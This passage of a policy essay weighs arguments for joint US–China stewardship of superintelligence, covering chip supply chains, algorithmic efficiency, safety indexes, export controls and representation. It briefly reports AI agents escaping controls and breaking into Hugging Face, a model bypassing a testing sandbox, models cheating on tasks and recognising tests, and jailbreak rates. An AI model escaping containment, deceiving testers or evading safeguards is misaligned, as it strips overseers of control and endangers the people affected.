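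The factory also needs wafers, optics, measuring instruments and chemicals, many of which come from Europe, Japan and South Korea. China is strongest at an earlier stage, in raw materials. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials that reach US chipmakers originate there.

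Most of the manufacturing then happens in Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. To supply the processor with data fast enough to keep it working, manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed beside the processor in the same package. South Korea is a leading producer of this memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, the Chinese company Huawei could go from producing just under 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 to around 1% as much in 2028.

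Packaging, which joins processor and memory into a finished unit, also happens mostly in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that this lets Epoch track the chips through customs records. Most of the chips then go to the United States, which has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, more than any one country can easily hold. They also warn against assuming that a government controls every company with headquarters or factories on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Even the United States cannot realistically become self-sufficient in chips, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that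 China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

Some analysts think that American influence makes up for what America lacks. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that TSMC belongs to the US sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from America and its allies. The argument has some merit, since US rules reach some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, which lets Washington restrict sales that take place entirely abroad. But this influence works only while allies such as the Netherlands and Japan cooperate. Brookings points out that American companies need European, Japanese and Korean suppliers as much as those countries need American processors. American influence also does little to support China's claim to an equal share in stewardship.

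### Necessary is not the same as sufficient

A country is necessary to an agreement if the agreement would fail without it. A group of countries is sufficient if an agreement among them would work without anyone else. Defenders of a duopoly can easily show that the United States and China are necessary and then write as if they had shown they are sufficient.

Suppose twelve factories discharge waste into a river, and the two largest produce 80% of it. No plan to clean the river can succeed without those two. But if the remaining 20% is enough to poison the water, the two cannot clean it by themselves, and their importance gives them no obvious right to write the rules for the other ten.

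A halt to superintelligence very probably requires both the United States and China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart's earlier work for MIRI (2024), notes a possible exception. Strict export controls and very strong security for AI models might preserve the American lead, and Washington could then control frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a time. But a lead of about six months leaves little margin for this, and the distillation Heffernan describes suggests that security has not been strong enough.

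The United States and China are not sufficient on their own, even in the judgment of people who want them to lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years. They say it is unclear how much further superintelligence lies beyond that frontier, so building it could take longer. Even so, two governments that controlled only their own laboratories would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

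Scher and colleagues think that a broader coalition led by the United States and China would be sufficient, but the added strength would come largely from other countries. Under the draft, inspectors would track new chips from the factory. The most important factories are in Taiwan, so someone there would have to let the inspectors in. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the two powers would have to settle whose permission counts before they could carry out a central part of the plan.

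Taiwan is also necessary in that sense. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea probably are too, since a country outside the agreement could use their equipment, materials and memory to start making its own AI chips. If being necessary were enough to make a state a steward, there would be at least six.

The supplier countries probably couldn't stop superintelligence for long by themselves. They could cut off most new chips, though this would badly damage their own economies, but Stanford HAI put the existing stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. On the same rough assumptions as before, 25,000 of these could perform 10^26 operations in three months. Only the governments of the countries where the chips are can control how their owners use them, and most of the chips are in the United States. The claim that only the United States and China can stop superintelligence is therefore false, but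 probably nobody can stop it for long without them.

### How the lead could wear away

The better algorithms that worry Scher and colleagues can spread through papers, former employees and published software. As they spread, the advantage of having more compute shrinks, at least for any fixed level of capability.

Suppose that training a system with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same training will take 10^26 / *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The requirement falls a hundredfold, to 10^24 FLOP, when *g*^*t* = 100, so *t* = log 100 / log *g*. This takes about 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and about 2.6 years if *g* is 6.

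The real rate is uncertain. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary source that draws on Epoch AI's language model research, reports that efficiency doubles every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is five to 14 months.

| Improvement in efficiency | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times a year (doubling every 14 months) | 7.8 years |
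| 2.8 times a year (doubling every 8 months) | 4.4 years |
| 3 times a year | 4.2 years |
| 5.3 times a year (doubling every 5 months) | 2.8 years |
| 6 times a year | 2.6 years |

If the computing power needed to train a dangerous system fell a hundredfold, many more actors could build one. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the 25,000 H100s that could do 10^26 FLOP in three months would cost nearly $800 million. Doing 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take 250 chips and about $8 million, which many universities and almost any government could afford. The fall would also bring the computing power needed down to the limit on training in the MIRI draft.

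The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Most of it still goes to the United States, but a country with a small, constant share can train larger models every year as the supply grows. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large training run, which would make a secret project easier to hide.

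Developers can also spread capability by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and adapt the model without paying for the original training. Chinese companies often publish the weights of models close to the frontier. This helps countries that could never have trained such models, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can withdraw the weights once they are published.

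The lead might last longer than the table suggests. The rates come from past language models, and progress could slow, particularly if governments restricted the research. A superintelligence might need techniques that work only at enormous scale. Running an AI system also takes compute, so a small country that trained a superintelligence might be able to run only a few copies, while an American company ran millions. Better algorithms also help the leaders, who could use them to build even stronger systems.

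That last point matters a good deal in a commercial race but much less for a steward. If a system is dangerous above a certain level of ability, it is still dangerous when an American laboratory has a better one. And if the two powers have halted their own training, as the MIRI draft requires, others can catch up.

### What capability can justify

The premise that whoever alone can manage a danger should manage it seems plausible partly because "manage" is vague. It could mean building superintelligence, preventing it or controlling it once it exists, which are different abilities. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody has the ability to control it. Developers in 2025 could not reliably stop users from getting round their models' safeguards, or stop the models themselves from cheating on tasks, and a much more capable system would probably be harder to control. If Scher and colleagues are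 right, a large lead in compute would let the two powers build superintelligence without being able to control it. The argument would then support preventing superintelligence, starting in the two powers' own laboratories, but not possessing it.

The word "alone" in the premise is also a problem. If the United States and China need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to prevent superintelligence, the premise implies that all six share the job. Differences in capability may still justify giving them different tasks. The United States and China would have the most to do because their laboratories are furthest ahead, while Taiwan might do more to track new chips.

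The argument is strong as a case for mutual risk reduction, and it hardly depends on its more doubtful premises. The American and Chinese governments can each do more than any other government to stop companies on their own territory from building something uncontrollable, and each can endanger everyone by failing to do so. This would still be true if ten other countries could also build superintelligence.

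Capability also supports open leadership fairly well. Other countries could write a treaty on superintelligence without the United States and China, but it would leave out nearly all the laboratories that might soon build it. It therefore makes sense for the two to prepare a first draft, just as the strong swimmers in the ferry example might organise the rescue. They would have to leave room for contributions from the countries whose factories and inspectors the agreement needed. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes how middle powers (advanced economies such as Japan and Canada) control neither compute nor leading models but have niches in the supply chain. Those niches are a reason to consult them from the start.

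The danger from a single uncooperative developer is a serious reason to want rules that cover every country, but it does not show that only the United States and China should write them. The speed of a small council could matter a great deal if superintelligence were months away and a larger body would take years to set up. The two powers might then be justified in imposing a temporary halt and obeying it themselves. They would still need another argument for continuing to govern without other countries once the larger body was possible.

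The ability to build superintelligence is almost no reason for the United States and China alone to possess it. They may have been first because of their companies, their markets and their access to Taiwanese factories, but none of these shows that they would use it for anyone else's benefit. If they kept others out by controlling chips, they would be like swimmers who forbid anyone else to learn to swim.

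As the American and Chinese lead shrinks and more countries become able to build dangerous systems, rules that bind everyone become more urgent, but capability gives the two powers less of a special qualification to write them. If efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, a council whose authority rested on their lead in compute would have reason to share that authority within about four years, even if it had done its job well.

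## The argument from a record of managing risk

One argument for joint stewardship is that the United States and China have dealt with dangerous AI longer than anyone else, have done so well, and have therefore earned the trust to continue as it grows more powerful. An airline may similarly give a pilot a larger aircraft after years of safe flying in a smaller one. Capability shows at most what the two powers could do, so a good record would add evidence of how they use it, including whether they consider anyone else's interests.

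A record that deserved this trust would show five things:

- Rules in force: governments bind AI developers with enforceable requirements as well as principles.
- Independent checks: people with no stake in the result test the systems and inspect the developers.
- Candour: developers and governments quickly tell those at risk when something has gone wrong.
- Correction: they find the cause and change what they do.
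- Restraint: they hold back even when it costs them money or an advantage.

Restraint matters most for a steward, because a duty to others makes little practical difference until it conflicts with the steward's own interests.

### Rules in force

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Its cyberspace regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), supervises licensing assessments for public chatbots, and the law requires an algorithm registry, as Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. In 2026 the CAC sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. But labelling rules do not help keep a powerful system under control.

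China has relied mostly on guidance to address that danger. A safety framework issued under the CAC in September 2024 covered the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A new edition a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes both editions, as well as May 2026 guidelines for AI agents, which act with much less supervision than chatbots. Under these guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Mills reports that a third edition of the framework, published in September 2026, covers agents and open-source models. In August, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding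 up research into broader AI legislation.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "super intelligence" means AI in general. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or supervising agency and names no auditors, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out.

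American states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, carries penalties of up to $1 million. Other states have passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois requires safety audits. The federal government has tried to weaken such laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers the dispute up to the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill for developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its sponsors first proposed to stop states from adding certain duties of their own, but a revised outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws remain in force. Democrats will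 control the next Congress and are likely to press for frontier safety rules, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

This makes it hard to say whose record counts. The federal government, not California, would sit on a US–China council, and it has spent much of the past year trying to override the strongest American rules.

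### Independent checks

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, covering 37 indicators such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. One area, "existential safety", is preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute averaged the grades into a score out of 4.3.

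| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | No |
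| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The five American companies average 1.78, a C-, and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a D-. Part of that gap is probably due to differences in disclosure. Four of the five American companies answered the survey, compared with one of the three Chinese companies, and ten of the 37 indicators measure how much a company shares. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, or verify what companies claim. It gave the graders a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge every company by American habits of self-governance. Still, none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and the reviewers called leaving the matter entirely to the government "complete passivity". They thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the rules those companies operate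 under.

It is therefore fairly plausible that the leading American companies deserve to rank above the Chinese ones, but the size of the gap means little. The low marks for existential safety are harder to dismiss, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about their preparations and the experts still gave them only a D+.

Governments also test models. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The testers ran DeepSeek's published weights on their own machines, without any of the filters that a company can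 add to its own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public, could not be tested this way and may have had such filters. The results are therefore a better guide to what anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model can do with it, which may be the bigger risk with an openly published model, than to how carefully DeepSeek runs its own chatbot.

CAISI's later reports on Chinese models mostly measure capability, but its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro still shows why outside tests matter. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American systems that were about two months old. CAISI used benchmarks it had committed to in advance, some of them not public, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. On a published science test, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a private software engineering test they scored 44% and 78%. In a report on another Chinese model, Kimi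 K3 scored 32% on a test of hacking skill. A higher score on that test means a more dangerous tool, but the test doesn't measure how well the developer manages the danger.

CAISI is part of the US government, whose own record is in question here, and its reports sometimes mix politics with measurement. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes a "CCP alignment score" for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The Straits Times reports that China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Outsiders do not yet have a general right to inspect the leading laboratories in either country.

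### Failures and what followed them

In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the work. A month later Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the sealed-off environment (or sandbox) in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it. The American failure was more serious because it reached another company's systems. Both episodes are evidence that developers cannot reliably contain the agents they already have.

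We know more about American failures than about Chinese ones, and the United States deserves some credit for that. State laws require companies to report critical incidents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has opened an investigation of several AI companies that will probably compel executives to testify, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). China's shorter list of public failures shouldn't count in its favor, because it could mean either that less went wrong or that less was reported.

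American openness has its limits, particularly in military work. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about his company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company cannot report harm from military uses it cannot see, and in this case the human decision that was meant to be the safeguard did not prevent the deaths.

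The accord is a relevant but slow correction. Under it, companies are supposed to stop their models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The standards would be in place about six months after the breach, and companies could still ignore them without penalty. China wrote its guidelines for agents before the summer's escapes, which suggests some foresight, but outsiders have little way to check whether developers follow them.

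### Restraint when it is costly

Several American companies once promised to stop development if their models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

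The companies did better in September, when Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cut back his company's development. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports both decisions, along with Amodei's warning about the security risk if Chinese companies pulled ahead. The companies' government was less willing to slow down, and Trump played down the need for it that month.

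Washington has restrained its companies when it saw a threat to national security. An export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. China is moving in the same direction. In October two ministries proposed banning the export of AI that is highly capable of hacking, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. Companies would also need a licence to export frontier models, including any with two trillion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was partly to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

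The draft Chinese rules would involve some sacrifice, because companies could lose foreign customers. But the rules would not stop anyone in China from building a system that copies itself. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, and it could still train them. Both governments have thus been more willing to keep dangerous AI away from foreigners than to stop their own companies from making it. A state that cared only about its own advantage would do much the same, so this restraint is poor evidence that either government would be a good steward for everyone else.

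### What the two powers have done together

The two countries' best-known joint achievement came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Werbach calls this a signed agreement, but the two governments announced it in separate accounts of a meeting. The statement was sensible, since a misunderstanding about this could kill millions. But it committed them to very little, because neither government had proposed letting a machine launch its missiles, and it gave neither a way to check on the other.

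Other commitments would require greater sacrifices. Werbach points out that a country can benefit from AI that finds unknown software flaws or persuades people to become spies, even though the same AI is dangerous in an enemy's hands. He doubts that either country will give up such uses. So far the two have no joint rules for developers or joint inspections, and the incident channel they agreed on in September still lacks public thresholds. Their record of managing risk together is too short to judge.

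Great powers have a longer record with nuclear weapons, and it gives some reason for caution. By 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union had lived through three decades of nuclear rivalry without a nuclear war. Hedley Bull, who had set out the special duties of great powers three years earlier, did not take the absence of nuclear war as proof that the two were fulfilling those duties. He expressed his doubt in the title of *The Great Irresponsibles?*, and he grew more disenchanted with both superpowers towards the end of his life. This was consistent with his theory that international order depended on the great powers being willing, as well as able, to act on the interests they shared with others. He knew that they could undermine world order as well as sustain it.

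Bull's disappointment with the two Cold War superpowers weakens the claim that a long time in charge proves a government is responsible. A government that has taken serious risks for years without disaster may just have been lucky. His criticism does not, however, show that the United States and China will fail now.

### From today's systems to superintelligence

Even an excellent record of managing today's AI would be only limited evidence about managing superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Developers learn by letting systems fail and then repairing them. Hugging Face could investigate its intruders and keep working, but a superintelligence that escaped might leave nobody able to investigate.

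Testing may also become less reliable as systems improve. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July that frontier models can already deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would give its developers a clean record until it caused serious harm. The panel had warned a month earlier that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

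We learn more from a bad record than from a good one. Suppose we initially give a candidate a 50% chance of being fit to manage superintelligence. Suppose too that 95% of fit candidates would manage today's AI well, but so would 60% of unfit ones, because today's AI is easier to manage. These figures are invented to show how the inference works. After a good record, the probability that the candidate is fit rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. After a bad one, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%.

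A defender of the two powers could object that everyone learns through failure. Air travel, for example, became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their procedures. This is a good objection, and it is why correction is one of the five criteria. But showing that the two powers were learning in this way would take several years of audits, published findings and fewer escapes, and most of the American measures are only a few months old.

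### Good enough, or only better than the others?

Perhaps the two powers need only a better record than the other candidates. The records of the most obvious rivals, the European Union and the United Kingdom, are hard to compare with those of the United States and China. The EU has some of the most developed AI legislation, but Mistral, the leading European company, came last in the safety index. According to Mills, the EU also postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028. Britain has a government institute that found a serious weakness in a leading Chinese model, which counts in its favour as an inspector. Neither has faced the hardest test, which is restraining one of its own companies when that company is among the world's most advanced. The United States and China have more experience of this, partly because their companies create most of the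 danger.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires an institution to compare well with the alternatives and to meet a minimum standard on basic human rights. The same structure makes sense for competence. How high the minimum should be depends on whether the job has to be done at all. If a patient will die without an operation, it is reasonable to choose the best surgeon available, even a mediocre one. But if the operation is optional and no surgeon can perform it safely, being the best available does not qualify a surgeon to perform it.

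If the danger from superintelligence is real, someone urgently has to stop companies from building it, and the American and Chinese governments are indispensable to that effort whatever their records. Their failures are a reason to let outsiders inspect the work. Building and keeping a superintelligence, however, is optional, at least for as long as the two can prevent others from doing so. To justify building one, they would have to show that they could do it safely, not just that they had managed risk better than Brussels or London. The agents that got loose in 2026 were far weaker than anything the two governments would have to control.

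## The argument from representing humanity

A skilled and careful government may still care only about its own citizens. Defenders of joint stewardship could answer that the United States and China can together speak for humanity. They govern more than a fifth of the world's people, produce about two-fifths of its output and have the two best-known rival systems of government. An arrangement that suits both may well suit most other people too.

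### Population and output

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2024) puts the world's population in 2026 at about 8.3 billion. The output shares below are for 2025 and come from the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2025). The last column adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

| | People | Share of people | Share of output at market exchange rates | Share of output adjusted for prices |
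|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 million | 4% | 26% | 15% |
| China | 1.41 billion | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 6.54 billion | 79% | 57% | 65% |
| India alone | 1.48 billion | 18% | 4% | 8% |

India and China are the two most populous countries, so population cannot be the reason for choosing the United States and China. India has more people than China and over four times as many as the United States. It also has a better claim than the United States to represent people who live in democracies. About 642 million Indians voted in the 2024 general election, nearly twice the population of the United States.

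A defender might say that population should count only among countries able to build superintelligence. In that case the United States and China are chosen for their capability, and population adds little to the argument.

The case for choosing the United States and China is stronger if countries are ranked by economic output, though the European Union as a whole produces slightly more than China at market exchange rates. But weighting people by what they produce would make one American count for about as much as thirty Indians. Companies give larger shareholders more votes because they have put in more money, but people's stake in staying alive does not grow with their income.

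### What it means to represent someone

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. In one, the representative has authority to act for others, as a lawyer does when a client signs a power of attorney. American voters give their government this authority in elections. Chinese citizens vote directly only for local congresses, under the Communist Party's supervision, and each level of congress chooses the one above it. The National People's Congress, at the top, elected Xi president in 2023 by 2,952 votes to none. Beijing calls the system "whole-process people's democracy" and stresses consultation between elections, but citizens cannot vote for another party to govern.

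People in other countries have authorised neither the American nor the Chinese government to represent them. Even American voters have only chosen a government for the United States, and they can't give it authority to act for people elsewhere.

Representation can also mean having to answer to people afterwards. American voters can punish a government they dislike, as they did in November's congressional elections. Chinese officials answer mainly to their superiors in the Party, though public anger sometimes changes policy, as it did when protests helped to end the strict Covid controls in 2022. Kenyans have no vote in either country. Accountability at home can even make a government a worse representative of foreigners, because a president may win votes by protecting American jobs at Kenya's expense.

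A third meaning is resemblance. An opinion poll represents a country in this sense if its sample has the same mix of people as the country. The United States and China together do not resemble humanity well. The median age is about 31 worldwide, but about 40 in China and 38 in the United States. The pair also leaves out every poor country and all of Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people and a median age of about 19. A thousand people picked at random from around the world would resemble humanity much better, although they might not decide wisely.

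Pitkin herself put most weight on what a representative does. In her view, to represent people is to act in their interests while remaining responsive to them. A representative may go against their wishes, but needs a good reason and owes them an explanation. Governments could in principle represent foreigners this way without giving them a vote.

It is doubtful that the US government represents even Americans in this sense on superintelligence. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 82% said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it can be controlled. In an earlier US poll, reported in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% wanted to wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and controllable. Both organisations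 campaign for stricter rules, and different wording might have produced lower figures. Still, the federal government relies on voluntary promises. It usually explains this by saying that slowing down would let China win, but that would no longer be a good reason if China had agreed to slow down too.

Foreigners have mixed views on whether either power considers their interests. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that a median of 75% of adults across 17 middle-income countries thought the United States interfered a great deal or a fair amount in other countries' affairs, while a median of 45% thought China did. In South Africa, 64% said that China took account of the interests of countries like theirs, compared with 42% for the United States. These figures reflect impressions rather than conduct, but a government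 that wanted to be responsive would have to take them seriously.

### What two rivals might get right

The best argument for this pair is that they have so little in common politically. Washington would object if Beijing wanted global rules requiring chatbots to avoid criticising governments, and Beijing would object to rules that favoured American companies. A rule that both could accept might therefore be acceptable to many governments that distrust one or the other. Each would also have a strong motive to expose the other's cheating, and its intelligence agencies would have some chance of detecting it.

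This argument works for some decisions and fails for others. If a town's two largest landlords belong to rival religions, families of both faiths can probably live with the school holiday dates the landlords agree on. But the landlords' religious differences do nothing to protect tenants when the two agree on rents.

The United States and China disagree about what AI may say on politics in much the same way as other countries do. On who may train or own powerful AI, however, the main division is between countries that have the technology and countries that don't, and both powers are on the same side. Both might like to keep their existing models while nobody else can train new ones, to charge others for access, and to exempt their own armed forces. Mutual inspection would catch one power cheating the other but would not prevent them from agreeing on rules that favour them both.

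In August 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though their political systems were at least as opposed as those of the United States and China today. Under the drafts, the existing nuclear powers would keep their weapons and other members would promise never to acquire any. Nearly every country eventually joined the treaty, so supporters of joint stewardship can fairly cite it as evidence that two rivals can write rules others accept. But the drafts lacked a binding commitment to disarmament talks, and states without nuclear weapons had to press for one themselves before it was added.

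China might reply that it already raises the concerns of poorer countries. In China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University contrasts treating AI as a strategic asset with treating it as a global public good, and says China takes the second approach. She points to the new World AI Cooperation Organization and to China's pledge of 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries. China also aligned itself closely with those countries at the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

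This gives China some claim to act in poorer countries' interests, at least over access to AI and training, but it doesn't give China authority to bargain for them. Nearly 40 states were founding members of the Group of Friends of Global Governance, which Beijing launched in December 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster (CGTN, 2026). That is about a fifth of the 193 countries that the UN convened in Geneva, by the count in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and joining the group doesn't authorize China to decide about superintelligence for them. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, notes that the African Union wants a part in designing global rules and has said since 2022 that Africans should set out their own AI policies.

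China's interests also diverge from those of the countries it speaks for. The export licences that Chinese ministries proposed in October may be wise, but they would let Beijing decide which developing countries get the supposed public good.

### A say for everyone affected

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. People who live beside a factory have a claim to be heard about its smoke even if they own no shares in the factory. If the smoke drifts across a border, the people on the other side seem to have the same claim.

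The standard difficulty is deciding who counts as affected. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), pointed out that this can depend on the decision itself. If a town is choosing between a dam and a new road, the farmers downstream are affected only if it chooses the dam, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect. This removes the circularity, but it gives the vote to implausibly many people. Almost any national budget might affect a fisherman in Peru, for example, but few people think he should vote on all of them.

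This very broad answer is quite reasonable for superintelligence. If the two powers allowed someone to build it, everyone would bear the risk of losing control of it, and if they prevented it, everyone would lose whatever cures and wealth it might have brought. Since every option affects people everywhere, we can identify who is affected before knowing which option will be chosen.

The stakes are also unusually equal. A rule about chip exports affects an engineer in Shenzhen more than a farmer in Kenya, but extinction would kill both. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. If a project carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, the level that the MIRI researchers call unacceptable, the expected number of deaths is 830 million, about 650 million of them outside the United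 States and China. On this principle, people outside the two countries should have nearly four-fifths of the power over whether the project goes ahead.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to the idea that people have a right to a say in any decision that deeply affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will deeply affect all of them, but they have no right to vote on whom she marries. Nozick was right that being affected is not always enough. But the woman is deciding about her own life, and the men had no prior claim to marry her. Someone who builds an uncontrollable machine risks the lives of other people, who do have a claim not to be killed. Nozick's objection therefore doesn't defeat the narrower principle that people should have a say before others expose them to a serious risk of death.

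The principle does not specify what form people's say should take. It could be a vote in an assembly, a right to be heard, or a government's power to refuse on its people's behalf. Future generations pose a harder problem, since they have an enormous stake but can't speak for themselves. The United States and China have no better claim to speak for them than anyone else.

Even campaigners against superintelligence can be vague about whose approval is needed. In the statement printed in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories demand a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute published its poll alongside this statement and surveyed only Americans. If only Americans' approval mattered, 4% of the people at risk could lift the ban for everyone else.

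How much representation the two powers need depends on what they want to do. They need nobody's permission to stop their own laboratories from endangering people abroad. If they propose a treaty, other governments can speak for their own citizens as long as they are free to reject it. A compulsory worldwide halt is harder to justify, because people outside the two countries would need some influence over its terms and when it ended. A decision to build superintelligence would need the most support.

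### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Almost nobody has been able to vote on any of this, but pollsters have asked whom people trust. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and of 3,605 Americans that March. Pew did not survey people in China. It asked respondents how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. For ten of the 25 countries surveyed, the table shows the percentage of respondents who had at least some trust in each. It also gives the median across all 25.

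| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
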